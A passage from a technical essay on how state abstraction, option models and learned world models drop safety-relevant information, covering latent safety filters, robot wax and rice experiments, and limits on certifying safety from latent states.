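As a calculation of average reward, this is correct if the agent really is equally likely to be in each state. Acting everywhere then earns 0.1 on average, compared with zero for never acting. A planner over ground states would earn 0.198 by acting everywhere except in the dangerous state. But the weights may come from data that do not match the agent's later experience. The action breaks even when the agent is in the dangerous state 2% of the time. If the true figure is 5%, the action loses 0.3 on average, while the planner's estimate is still a gain of 0.1.

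The tolerance condition prevents this merger, because the action's value differs by 10 within the fiber. A method that limits the *average* error might allow it. The averaged value is wrong by 0.1 in 99 states and by 9.9 in the other, so the mean error is only 0.198.

Averaging distorts probabilities in the same way. In an example from *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, an action leads to a particular state with probability 0.1 from one member of a fiber and never from the other. The merged model gives 0.05 for both. If reaching that state were a failure, the planner would underestimate the risk by half from the first member and avoid a nonexistent risk from the second.

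In the models so far, each ground state has one weight for all actions. *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (2024) describes a richer kind of model in which the weights can differ between actions, and notes that it can approximate the ground problem better. In the example, a designer could plan for the worst member of the fiber instead of the average one by putting all the weight for the dangerous action on the dangerous state and leaving the other actions' weights unchanged. The planner would then value the dangerous action at $-9.8$ and never take it, but it would also give up 0.2 in the 99 harmless states.

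### The vase with a penalty

The same dilution affects the grid robot once the designer adds a penalty $c$ for breaking the vase. The direct route earns 0.81 and breaks the vase on the second move, so the penalty counts with a discount of 0.9. The detour earns $0.9^4 = 0.6561$. A planner over ground states that starts with the vase intact takes the detour when

$$0.81 - 0.9c < 0.6561, \quad \text{that is, when } c > 0.171.$$

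A planner that tracks only position has a single abstract state for L2, the cell to the left of the vase. Moving right from there incurs the penalty if the vase is intact and nothing if it is already broken. With equal weights, the averaged penalty is $c/2$, and the planner takes the detour when

$$0.81 - 0.45c < 0.6561, \quad \text{that is, when } c > 0.342.$$

When the penalty is between the two thresholds, the designer has set it high enough to make the detour the better route, but the robot still takes the direct route and breaks the vase. At $c = 0.25$, for example, the planner expects the direct route to be worth about 0.70, but its true value is 0.585, which is less than the detour's.

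If the intact states have weight $w$, the threshold is $0.171/w$. With $w = 1$, the planner makes the right choice whenever the vase starts out intact. With $w = 0.1$, the penalty must exceed 1.71. Such a low weight could easily arise if the designer estimates the weights from the logs of a robot that often broke the vase early and then kept driving around, because the vase would already be broken in most of the recorded visits to L2. The planner would then underestimate the expected penalty for breaking an intact vase.

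Raising the penalty well above the threshold solves the problem for this vase, but the robot then takes the detour even when there is nothing left to protect. The designer also has to know roughly how much averaging will shrink the penalty.

### Actions that skip from subgoal to subgoal

An agent can also compress time, by planning with long actions such as "go to the hallway" instead of single moves. The usual formal version is an option. As Abel defines it, an option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. To plan with an option $o$, the agent needs a model of what it does, and the standard one has two parts:

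$$R_\gamma(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\right], \qquad T_\gamma(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k} \gamma^k\, p(s',k \mid s,o).$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the rewards along the way, $k$ is the number of steps the option takes, and $p(s',k \mid s,o)$ is the probability that it ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, write that such models "jump directly from a start state to an end state". The model leaves out the states in between, except for their effect on the total reward and on where and when the option ends.

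A model that skips intermediate steps can still capture lasting damage, because a full ground end state records the broken vase. It misses events that leave no trace in that state. If the robot passes dangerously close to a person who then walks on, the start and end states are the same as on a safe trip.

Other models keep less information. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022), the model from a state to a subgoal holds only two numbers: the discounted reward along the way and a discount for the time taken. These would be 0.81 and 0.729 for the direct route and about 0.656 and 0.590 for the detour, and neither pair records anything about the vase. Abel proposes a simpler option model that replaces the full distribution of durations with their average. In one example from the thesis, an option takes two steps about half the time and much longer otherwise, and the model treats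 it as taking five. Under this model, the option would seem safe for a robot whose battery lasts six steps, but many of the longer runs would drain the battery.

As with merged states, if the designer subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, the planner cannot tell from the total how much harm an option causes, so it cannot enforce a separate limit on harm.

How the agent learns its options matters too. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) uses two rooms joined by a hallway. The goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and a region between the start and the hallway gives $-1$ per step. An option trained to reach the hallway by the shortest path crosses this region. A reward-respecting option, trained to reach the hallway while collecting as much reward as possible, goes around it. The planner found the best route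 with either option because it could also use single moves, but it needed more computation with the shortest-path option than with no option. With only the shortest-path option and no single moves, it would have had to cross the region. The reward-respecting option avoids the region only because the designer included the penalty in the reward.

### What the joint results guarantee

Chapter 9 of Abel's thesis combines the two kinds of compression. Each option belongs to one abstract state, can start in any ground state in that abstract state's fiber, and stops as soon as the agent leaves the fiber. If each room of a building is an abstract state, the options are different ways of leaving a room. Every plan that assigns one option to each abstract state therefore corresponds to exactly one ordinary policy over ground states, so the plan's value loss is well defined.

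The chapter's simplest guarantee concerns options that are nearly as good as optimal behavior. Suppose that every abstract state has an option that loses at most $\varepsilon_Q$ in value, from any ground state in the fiber, compared with acting optimally throughout. Then the best plan over options loses at most $\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$. For $\varepsilon_Q = 0.01$ this is 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 at 0.99, compared with 2 and 200 under the earlier bound. The two bounds are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers the plan that the planner actually finds, while this one covers the best plan that the options can express. Abel also proves a converse: if the best plan loses at most $\eta$, then for every ground state there is an option that loses at most $\eta$. Under two further assumptions about how values carry over between levels, the guarantee extends to hierarchies,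 with a loss that grows in proportion to the number of levels.

These guarantees concern only reward. Suppose the grid is divided into a left half and a right half, and the robot's only option is "keep moving right" in the left half and a shortest path to the goal in the right half. This set of options has zero value loss, but its only plan from the start runs through the vase. Adding a second option to the left half, "go to the upper row, then right", would make the detour possible, but the theorem doesn't require it.

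Extra options also slow learning. Abel tested four learning algorithms on a grid of four rooms and found that, with the same amount of experience, each learned a worse policy as the number of options per room grew. A designer who wants the agent to have safe alternatives may therefore have to train it for longer.

The construction does have one safety advantage, because the policy inside an option reads the ground state even though the planner works only with abstract states. An option for the left half could check the vase, then take the upper row if the vase is intact and drive straight on if it is broken. The planner would not need to represent the vase if someone built or trained the option to take it into account.

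### What a safety cost along the way would require

To limit harm during an option, the planner needs a second model for cost, next to the one for reward. Sutton and colleagues use general value functions, which add up any chosen signal along an option in the way that an ordinary value function adds up reward. With a safety cost $c_i$ at step $i$, this gives

$$C_\gamma(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} c_k\right].$$

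The planner can add up these costs over a chain of options, as it does with rewards, and compare the total with a limit. But the cost has to be measured at every step while the option runs during training, because a sensor that takes readings only at the subgoals would miss the same events that the option model omits.

A discounted sum may also be the wrong quantity. At a discount factor of 0.99, a harm at the fiftieth step gets only 61% of the weight of the same harm at the first step. Someone who wants to limit the chance that the robot *ever* enters a hazard needs an undiscounted probability for each option. Even a low limit per option can allow a much higher risk over a whole plan. If each of ten consecutive options has a 1% chance of entering the hazard regardless of its starting state, the total chance is about 9.6%.

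The cost model must also hold for each ground state from which the option can start. If the planner has only the average cost over the fiber, an option that is dangerous from one in 100 starting states will look almost harmless, as in the earlier example.

Finally, the set of options has to contain a safe one. Abel's proof can be adapted to this case. Suppose a policy over ground states respects the cost limit, and every abstract state has a single option that, from every ground state in its fiber, earns at most $\varepsilon_R$ less than this policy and costs at most $\varepsilon_C$ more, if the agent returns to the policy afterward. The plan made up of these options then earns at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ less than the policy and costs at most $\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ more. The same option has to meet both conditions, so it isn't enough to have one option that is fast but dangerous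 and another that is safe but slow. The tolerance on cost must also be very small when the discount factor is high. At a discount factor of 0.99, an $\varepsilon_C$ of 0.01 allows an excess cost of 1, which is enough to permit breaking a vase if that has a cost of 1.

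## Learned world models: what training keeps and what it drops

In the examples so far, a designer chose the abstraction function, or an algorithm searched for one that met a stated condition. Many current agents learn it from data. A neural network called the encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a list of numbers much shorter than the image. A second network, the predictor, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Together they form a world model, and the agent plans by running the predictor forward under different actions.

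Training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong their outputs are. Without a list of distinctions to keep, the encoder tends to keep those that reduce the loss, as far as its capacity and the data allow. Three losses are common, and many systems combine them.

| The model learns to predict | What enters the loss | What the encoder can drop at no cost |
|---|---|---|
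| The observation | Everything the sensors record | Whatever the sensors miss |
| Reward and value | Rewards and returns, often also the agent's own choices | Whatever never affects them |
| The next latent state | Actions and the latent states themselves | Anything, if the rest is predictable and varied |

### Reconstructing the observation

World models in the Dreamer family add a decoder, a network that turns the latent state back into an image, and the loss compares this image with the real one. This seems to help the grid robot, because if its camera can see the vase, a latent state that omits the vase produces a worse image, even though the vase doesn't affect the reward.

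The reconstruction error from leaving out an object depends on how large the object is in the image. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the stop signal is a lamp of four pixels that is on half of the time. A decoder without the lamp's state minimizes its expected error by painting the lamp half bright, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel and 1 in total. Getting the floor's texture wrong by 0.05 per pixel across the whole image gives a total squared error of about 10. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces the error more by storing the floor's texture than by storing the lamp's state.

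Several recent papers start from this problem. Li (2026) notes in *Contrastive World Models* that irrelevant information can dominate the objective in visually complex scenes, and *TaskSense* (2026) describes how performance falls when the relevant objects fill only a small part of the image. *StarWM* (2026) reconstructs only the regions that a learned attention mechanism selects, which by default are objects the agent can control and predict. A robot can't control a supervisor's lamp or easily predict it, so it could lose the signal with this method too.

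A low pixel error also doesn't show that a model predicts the important moments correctly. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) took Atari world models that predict 60 steps ahead, replaced some of the predicted frames with real ones, and measured how much this reduced the error in the predicted return. Replacing the few steps around a reward or the end of a game removed a median of 70% of the return error, even though pixel error was about the same at those steps as at others. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel error removed 15%.

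Squared error causes a further problem when several futures are possible, because the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average. If an object appears in one future out of ten, that prediction shows only a faint trace of it. Liu and Tang compared a model trained on squared error with a diffusion model, which samples one possible next frame. In the game Freeway, a detector could find 9% of reward events in the frames predicted by the squared-error model and 94% in those predicted by the diffusion model. In Seaquest, the share rose only from 6% to 36%.

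A model may omit facts that show up only over time, even though its observations contain them. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a model to predict the next token, a small piece of an encoded observation. A hidden coefficient governed how strongly successive values in the data depended on each other. Learning it would have reduced the loss by only about 0.3%, and Vakalis could not find it in any part of the model's state. The model learned the coefficient from the same data when it had an additional output that had to predict it. This was an exploratory result in one environment, but a model could plausibly omit a robot's brake wear in the same way.

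### Predicting reward and value

A designer can avoid the cost of drawing floors by training the model only on what a planner uses. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Their definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$, which looks one step ahead and scores the next state with some function $v$:

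$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same operator with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

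Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that satisfy this condition. With finitely many states, only the true dynamics remain once there are as many independent functions as states and the policies cover every action. On the grid, that would take 30 functions, and most training deliberately uses far fewer.

A year later, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) required only that the model give each policy in $\Pi$ its correct value. They proved that if this holds for all deterministic policies, an optimal plan in the model is also optimal in the environment. They also considered states with two parts, $x$ and $y$. If the values of the policies in $\Pi$ depend only on $x$, the model can give $y$ arbitrary dynamics.

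The position-only abstraction leaves out the vase, but a value-equivalent model may include one and wrongly predict that it mends itself after the robot drives on, or that the stop signal switches off whenever the robot moves. The model still assigns the correct value to every policy that depends only on position, but a safety check that reads its vase variable gets a wrong answer.

The choice of policies can prevent some of this. If a policy waits while the signal is on, its value depends on when the signal switches off. Including such policies in $\Pi$ therefore makes the signal relevant to value, even though the signal isn't part of the reward function.

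The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced. Its model consists of three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The encoder $h$ turns past observations into a latent state $s^0$. For each step $k$ of a planned action sequence, $g$ predicts a reward and the next latent state, and $f$ predicts a policy and a value. The loss compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, and the policy with the result of a tree search. It also compares the value with later rewards plus an estimate of what follows, but it has no term that compares a latent state with an observation.

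In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether this training yields a value-equivalent model. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models' predictions were accurate over a step or two, but errors grew with the horizon, even for the agent's own behavior. Errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies the same agent learned later.

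MuZero plays well partly because its learned policy steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only to a degree in Cart Pole. Safety checks often concern the actions that a trained agent rarely takes, where the model is less accurate. MuZero is an older algorithm, and He and colleagues caution against applying their results to methods that add further training losses.

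*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) shows that losses like MuZero's favor models with too little variance if the model itself is random. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and to one worth $-9$ with probability 0.1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9. The loss averages the squared difference between a value sampled from the model and one sampled from the environment. A perfect model has a loss of $9 + 9 = 18$, since both samples vary. A model that always predicts a state worth 0 has a loss of 9, so training favors it even though it omits the 10% chance of the bad outcome.

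Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the model's variance, which gives both models a loss of 9. The perfect model no longer does worse, which is enough for a planner that maximizes expected reward. It isn't enough for someone who wants to limit the probability of disaster, because the loss still doesn't favor the perfect model.

Researchers still build on value equivalence. *VPFlow* (2026), a planner that uses recorded data to reach goals, treats two predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for the goal. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) use a maze to explain what a single goal can leave undetermined. If the only reward is at the goal, a cell at distance $d$ from the goal has value $\gamma^d$, so the values don't distinguish cells at the same distance, such as the vase's cell and the harmless one above the goal.

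Letcher and colleagues also prove that a rich enough set of goals determines the dynamics. In practice, they extracted a model from an agent trained on only four position goals for a simulated arm, and the model was also good enough to plan for target velocities. But velocity affects later positions, so it mattered indirectly to the original goals, unlike a broken vase.

Vakalis measured how much a single value target adds to a model's latent state when reconstruction mainly captures something else. The images combined four relevant coordinates with a visually stronger distractor. With one value target, a linear readout of the latent state recovered 10% of the variance of the four coordinates, against 76.5% when the model had to predict all four. With one to four independent targets, the latent state contained exactly as many coordinates as there were targets. According to Vakalis, giving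 one target more weight cannot make up for missing ones. So one combined penalty for several harms may be a poor way to make a model represent each of them.

### Predicting the next latent state

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, have no decoder and need no reward. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation. An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by mapping every observation to the same point, so designers add a term to discourage this. One such term, SIGReg, pushes the latent states toward a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction.

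Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder drops exactly what a controller needs. They study unstable modes, which are patterns of motion in which a small deviation grows unless someone corrects it, as when a balanced pole starts to tip. A linear system with two quantities and one action shows how this can happen:

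$$u_{t+1} = 1.1\,u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + a_t.$$

If the encoder keeps only $s$, rescaled to the right spread, the next latent state is exactly predictable from the current one and the action, so the prediction error is zero. If $s$ also follows a bell curve in the data, the collapse term is at its minimum. But the latent state then contains no information about $u$. Judged by the latent state, a controller that brings $s$ to zero and then stops acting has succeeded, even as a deviation of 0.01 in $u$ grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that a controller working from latent states can stabilize the system if and only if every mode that doesn't die out by itself remains observable through the encoder.

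Their remedy is an inverse-dynamics loss. Another network must reconstruct all the actions in a short window from the latent states at its start and end. In the example, the final value of $s$ after two steps is $0.25s_0 + 0.5a_0 + a_1$. This is one equation with two unknown actions, so the network cannot recover both if the encoder keeps only $s$. The final value of $u$ supplies the second equation. They prove for linear systems that if the reconstruction is perfect and the actions in the data are varied enough, the encoder has kept every direction that actions can reach within the window. As the window grows, the directions that actions influence most come to match the unstable ones.

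Perfect reconstruction is impossible when the window contains more action values than the latent state has dimensions, so the loss only encourages the encoder to keep these directions. It still helped considerably. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, Toso and colleagues derived a standard feedback controller from a linear approximation of each learned model. The controller succeeded in all ten trials with inverse dynamics and in none of ten with SIGReg. Two planners that repeatedly optimized whole action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with either model. The SIGReg models had therefore kept enough information for replanning, but not in a form that the simpler controller could use.

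Planning did suffer in Walker2D, where a two-legged robot must walk. With the two models trained with SIGReg, the robot moved forward 0.06 and 0.66 meters on average, and with the one with inverse dynamics it moved 9.15 meters. It moved 14.43 meters when the planner used the true simulator.

Training on inverse dynamics preserves information about what actions change, which isn't the same as what people care about. On the grid, two successive positions usually reveal the robot's move, so encoding the vase does little to reduce a loss that reconstructs single actions. Encoding it can help over a longer window because, if the robot goes from the upper left corner to the goal in four moves, an intact vase shows that the robot took the upper row. Encoding the stop signal helps in neither case if the data come from a robot that ignored it.

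### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter uses a world model to check the actions that a robot's task policy proposes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the four usual steps for building such a filter.

1. Someone labels recorded observations as safe or unsafe.
2. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give latent states of safe situations a positive number and those of unsafe ones a negative number.
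3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates a safety value,
$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$
where $z'$ is the predicted latent state after action $a$, and also learns a fallback policy that picks the safest action.
4. At run time, the robot carries out the proposed action if the safety value of the predicted result is above a small threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

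An ordinary value adds up rewards, so later gains can offset a bad moment. This one records the worst moment on the best available path. If the classifier gives 0.5, 0.2 and $-0.1$ along that path, the safety value is $-0.1$, and the model predicts a failure that no action can prevent. (During training, a discounted version of the equation makes learning easier.)

A simpler variant, model-predictive shielding, does not use the safety value. It simulates the next few proposed actions and switches to a fixed backup plan if the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold at any step. Both variants need a latent state that distinguishes safe from unsafe situations and a predictor that correctly predicts the results of actions. Even if the model predicts safe outcomes, the guarantee applies to the real robot only under further conditions.

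### The wax and rice experiments

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such filters on a robot arm when a camera did not show everything relevant to safety. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. They trained a Dreamer-style model on 180 recorded lifts, once with color images only and once with color and infrared images. The task policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to intervene.

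The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed in 85% of them. The temperature was barely visible in the color images, so the camera-only encoder had little to work with. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations don't show whether the robot is currently violating the constraint. The labels for both models came from infrared images, and the camera-only encoder was trained with them, so wrong labels did not cause the failures.

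In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and it had to avoid spilling. A camera can show a spill as it happens, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. This creates a prediction gap, because the model can recognize the failure but cannot reliably predict it. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 movements, half of them with an empty bottle, and trained one model with the camera alone and one with an additional touch sensor on the gripper. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle, using a task policy trained to spill, with no intervention. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for over half of the action chunks that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one such chunk.

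Both gaps would be easier to handle if designers could detect them before deployment. For estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The ratio $I/H(Y)$ is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. They estimate a lower bound on this ratio by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output. For the wax, the estimate was 0.221 with color images and 0.801 with infrared. Accuracy was 87% with color and 97% with infrared, which made the color images look much more informative than they were.

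The same measure does not capture the prediction gap. In the rice task, the camera scored 0.962 because it shows spills well once they have happened. Kim and colleagues therefore also gave each model three frames, let it predict up to the 16th, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. The overall scores for rice were again almost equal, but when the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. For wax, the model with infrared was right in over 93% of disagreements. Most of the camera-only wax model's errors were false alarms. In one recording, it predicted that the wax would overheat although the pan was already coming off the hotplate.

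This helps explain why the camera-only filter left the pan in place. Its fallback policy had learned from a model that did not reliably connect lifting the pan with safety. Kim and colleagues addressed this by training a third model that received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The robot did not need an infrared camera when it used the resulting filter.

| Wax task | Camera only | Camera and infrared | Camera, trained to reconstruct infrared |
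|---|---|---|---|
| Share of label uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.853 | 0.15 |
| Score for predicted safety (F1, maximum 1) | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| Pan lifted, out of 20 trials | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Infrared brightness at intervention (unsafe above 0.75) | 0.587 ± 0.303 | 0.695 ± 0.073 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The third filter lifted the pan every time, although its encoder revealed no more about the current temperature than the camera-only filter's. The camera shows whether the pan is on the hotplate, so the filter could learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not when to lift it. It intervened earlier than the filter with infrared, and at much more varied temperatures.

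For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the models unchanged and adjusted the shield's threshold. They collected 50 spills and set the threshold so that the shield would let about 12% of such spills through. This procedure, called conformal calibration, supports that rate on average for future spills, if they resemble the 50 collected ones. The camera-only model had rated many real spills as unlikely, so its shield had to intervene once the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, compared with 24% for the model with touch.

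With a full bottle, both calibrated shields let the robot pour in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the shield with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only shield in 18%. With only the camera, full and empty bottles mostly map to the same abstract state, so the camera-only shield treated them nearly alike. Calibration reduced spills to the chosen rate, but it also made the camera-only shield block most harmless pours.

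A simulation in the same paper shows how a filter can go wrong when failures become visible late. A vehicle heats up in a hot region and must leave before it overheats, but in the color images it looks burnt only after it has left. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle out. The camera-only filter stopped it inside the hot region, where it overheated without ever looking burnt, because staying counted as safer than leaving when safety was measured from the latent state.

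### Missing information and invented futures

A world model can also miss a hazard that its sensors show clearly. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle, both visible in the images. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle, and when they had the model predict one, the car in the predicted images jumped out of the rectangle to a safe spot. A filter that learns from predictions like this will rate the drive as safe.

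Researchers say a world model hallucinates when it predicts a future that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and distinguished three forms of hallucination. In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current scene, for instance by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a familiar one. In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly changes when the action does. In scene-diverging hallucination, a long prediction includes impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

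They attribute all three mainly to limited data. The maze example also loses distinctions in the sense used here, because the encoder gives two different mazes nearly the same latent state even though their camera images differ. A filter that reads that latent state would plan around the wrong walls.

A system can often measure signs of sparse training data while it runs. Hansen and Wang use three such signs: how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how unsteady the prediction is while the model computes it, and how much repeated predictions of the same step differ. All three tracked the real prediction error on held-out data. The researchers then used them to decide which new data to collect, and could adapt the model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 recorded runs.

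Seo and colleagues build the warning into the filter. They train several predictors on the same data and measure their disagreement $u$ about what an action will lead to. Checking only the predicted latent state would not be enough, because a hallucinated future can look perfectly ordinary. They then replace the classifier's output by

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold calibrated on familiar data and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state is unsafe or if the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$, so the filter steers away from known failures and from unfamiliar situations in the same way. In simulation and on a robot arm, they report, it recognized risks early and reliably proposed safe, familiar actions.

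This check would probably not have prevented the rice spills. Its disagreement measure is designed to leave out randomness that more data cannot remove. Because full and empty bottles were equally common in the training data, several camera-only predictors could agree that a tilted bottle spills about half the time. More recordings of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but the robot would still need a touch sensor or some other clue to tell whether the bottle it was holding was full.

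## When a safety guarantee on abstract states holds in the real system

A latent safety filter computes its safety value from latent states, but it is meant to keep the real pan or bottle safe. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues work out when a guarantee about latent states also holds for the real system. Whether it holds depends on how the dropped information changes over time. The mutual-information score that Kim and colleagues computed for the wax and rice tasks doesn't measure that change, because it concerns only the current safety label.

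### The least safe state in a fiber

Let $x$ be the ground state and $z = \phi(x)$ the latent state. A true safety function $h$ assigns each ground state a number, and the state is safe when $h(x) \ge 0$. A certificate is a function $b$ of the latent state that never exceeds true safety:

$$b(\phi(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every reachable } x.$$

If $b$ is non-negative, $h$ must be non-negative too, and the real state is safe. Since $b$ has only one value for a whole fiber, that value can't exceed $h$ at any reachable member:

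$$b(z) \le \inf\{\,h(x) : \phi(x) = z,\ x \text{ reachable}\,\}.$$

If a fiber contains one reachable state with $h = 5$ and another with $h = -1$, the certificate can be at most $-1$ on that fiber, so a filter that relies on it has to treat both states as unsafe.

A state is reachable if the system can get to it from one of the permitted starting states under the controller in use. On the grid, let $h$ be 1 while the vase is intact and $-1$ once it is broken. Suppose the vase always starts intact, nobody else touches it, and the robot always takes the detour. Then no state with a broken vase is reachable, so $b = 1$ is a valid certificate in every cell the robot visits, even though a planner over positions can't represent the vase. If the vase may already be broken at the start, each of those cells has a reachable state with a broken vase, so $b$ can be at most $-1$ there.

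### A hidden variable that grows

The central example of Mootz and colleagues has two variables. With simple numbers put in, it is

$$\dot{x}_1 = u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - x_2,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change and $u$ is the action. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, so $z = x_1$. Let $x_1$ start at 0, and let the controller, which receives only $z$, choose $u = 0$.

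If $x_2$ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and $h$ remains 1. If it starts at 0.01, it grows as $0.01e^t$, and $h$ reaches zero at $t = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

| Time | Latent state | True safety, $x_2$ starts at 0 | True safety, $x_2$ starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −3.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −219 |

A certificate would need a value $b(0)$ at or below every number in the last column, however long the run continues, and no such value exists.

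The latent model correctly predicts that the latent state changes at rate $u$. Its error is zero in every state, so it isn't the source of the problem, and more training data or a larger predictor could not improve it. The function $1 - z$ passes the usual tests for a safety barrier in the latent model and stays at 1 throughout both runs. But it isn't a certificate for the real system, because it exceeds true safety whenever $x_2$ is positive.

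A monitor that reads only latent states and actions can't help either. These are identical in the two runs at every moment, so any calculation based on their history gives the same result in both. The monitor therefore raises an alarm in both runs, including the safe one, or in neither. Mootz and colleagues state this as a corollary of their impossibility result. It covers monitors that use safety values, barriers, prediction error or disagreement among several latent predictors. It doesn't cover a monitor that reads the camera image directly, which could still detect $x_2$ if the image shows it.

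Checking prediction error can help when the problem affects the latent state. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicts. Disagreement among an ensemble of predictors stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed, because the predictors were all wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. This error rose sharply in the slippery zone, the filter became more conservative, and the car avoided the obstacle. In the two-variable system, the same error would remain zero. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

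### The three conditions behind the impossibility result

The dropped variable in the example has three properties:

1. It is unobservable, meaning that it never influences the latent state.
2. It is unstable, so a small difference grows.
3. True safety has no lower limit on the reachable part of the fiber.

If the hidden variable is observable, a monitor can in principle recover it. Suppose that $\dot{x}_1 = u + c\,x_2$ for some small nonzero $c$. A monitor can then compute $x_2 = (\dot{z} - u)/c$ from the latent state's rate of change, but dividing by a small $c$ magnifies measurement errors. With $c = 0.001$ and errors of up to 0.01 in $\dot{z}$, a single reading can distinguish the hidden variable from noise only after it reaches 10, at about $t = 6.9$, which is 2.3 time units after the system became unsafe. Averaging many readings would help, but Mootz and colleagues leave open how the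 time needed and the sensitivity to noise change as the leak gets smaller. This question may matter more in practice than the exact result, since learned encoders probably leak a little information about most variables.

If the hidden variable is stable, it shrinks or settles instead of growing, and a designer can allow for the largest value it takes.

The third condition is easy to overlook, and a small change to the example shows that it can't be dropped. Let true safety be

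$$h = 1 - x_1 - \tanh(x_2).$$

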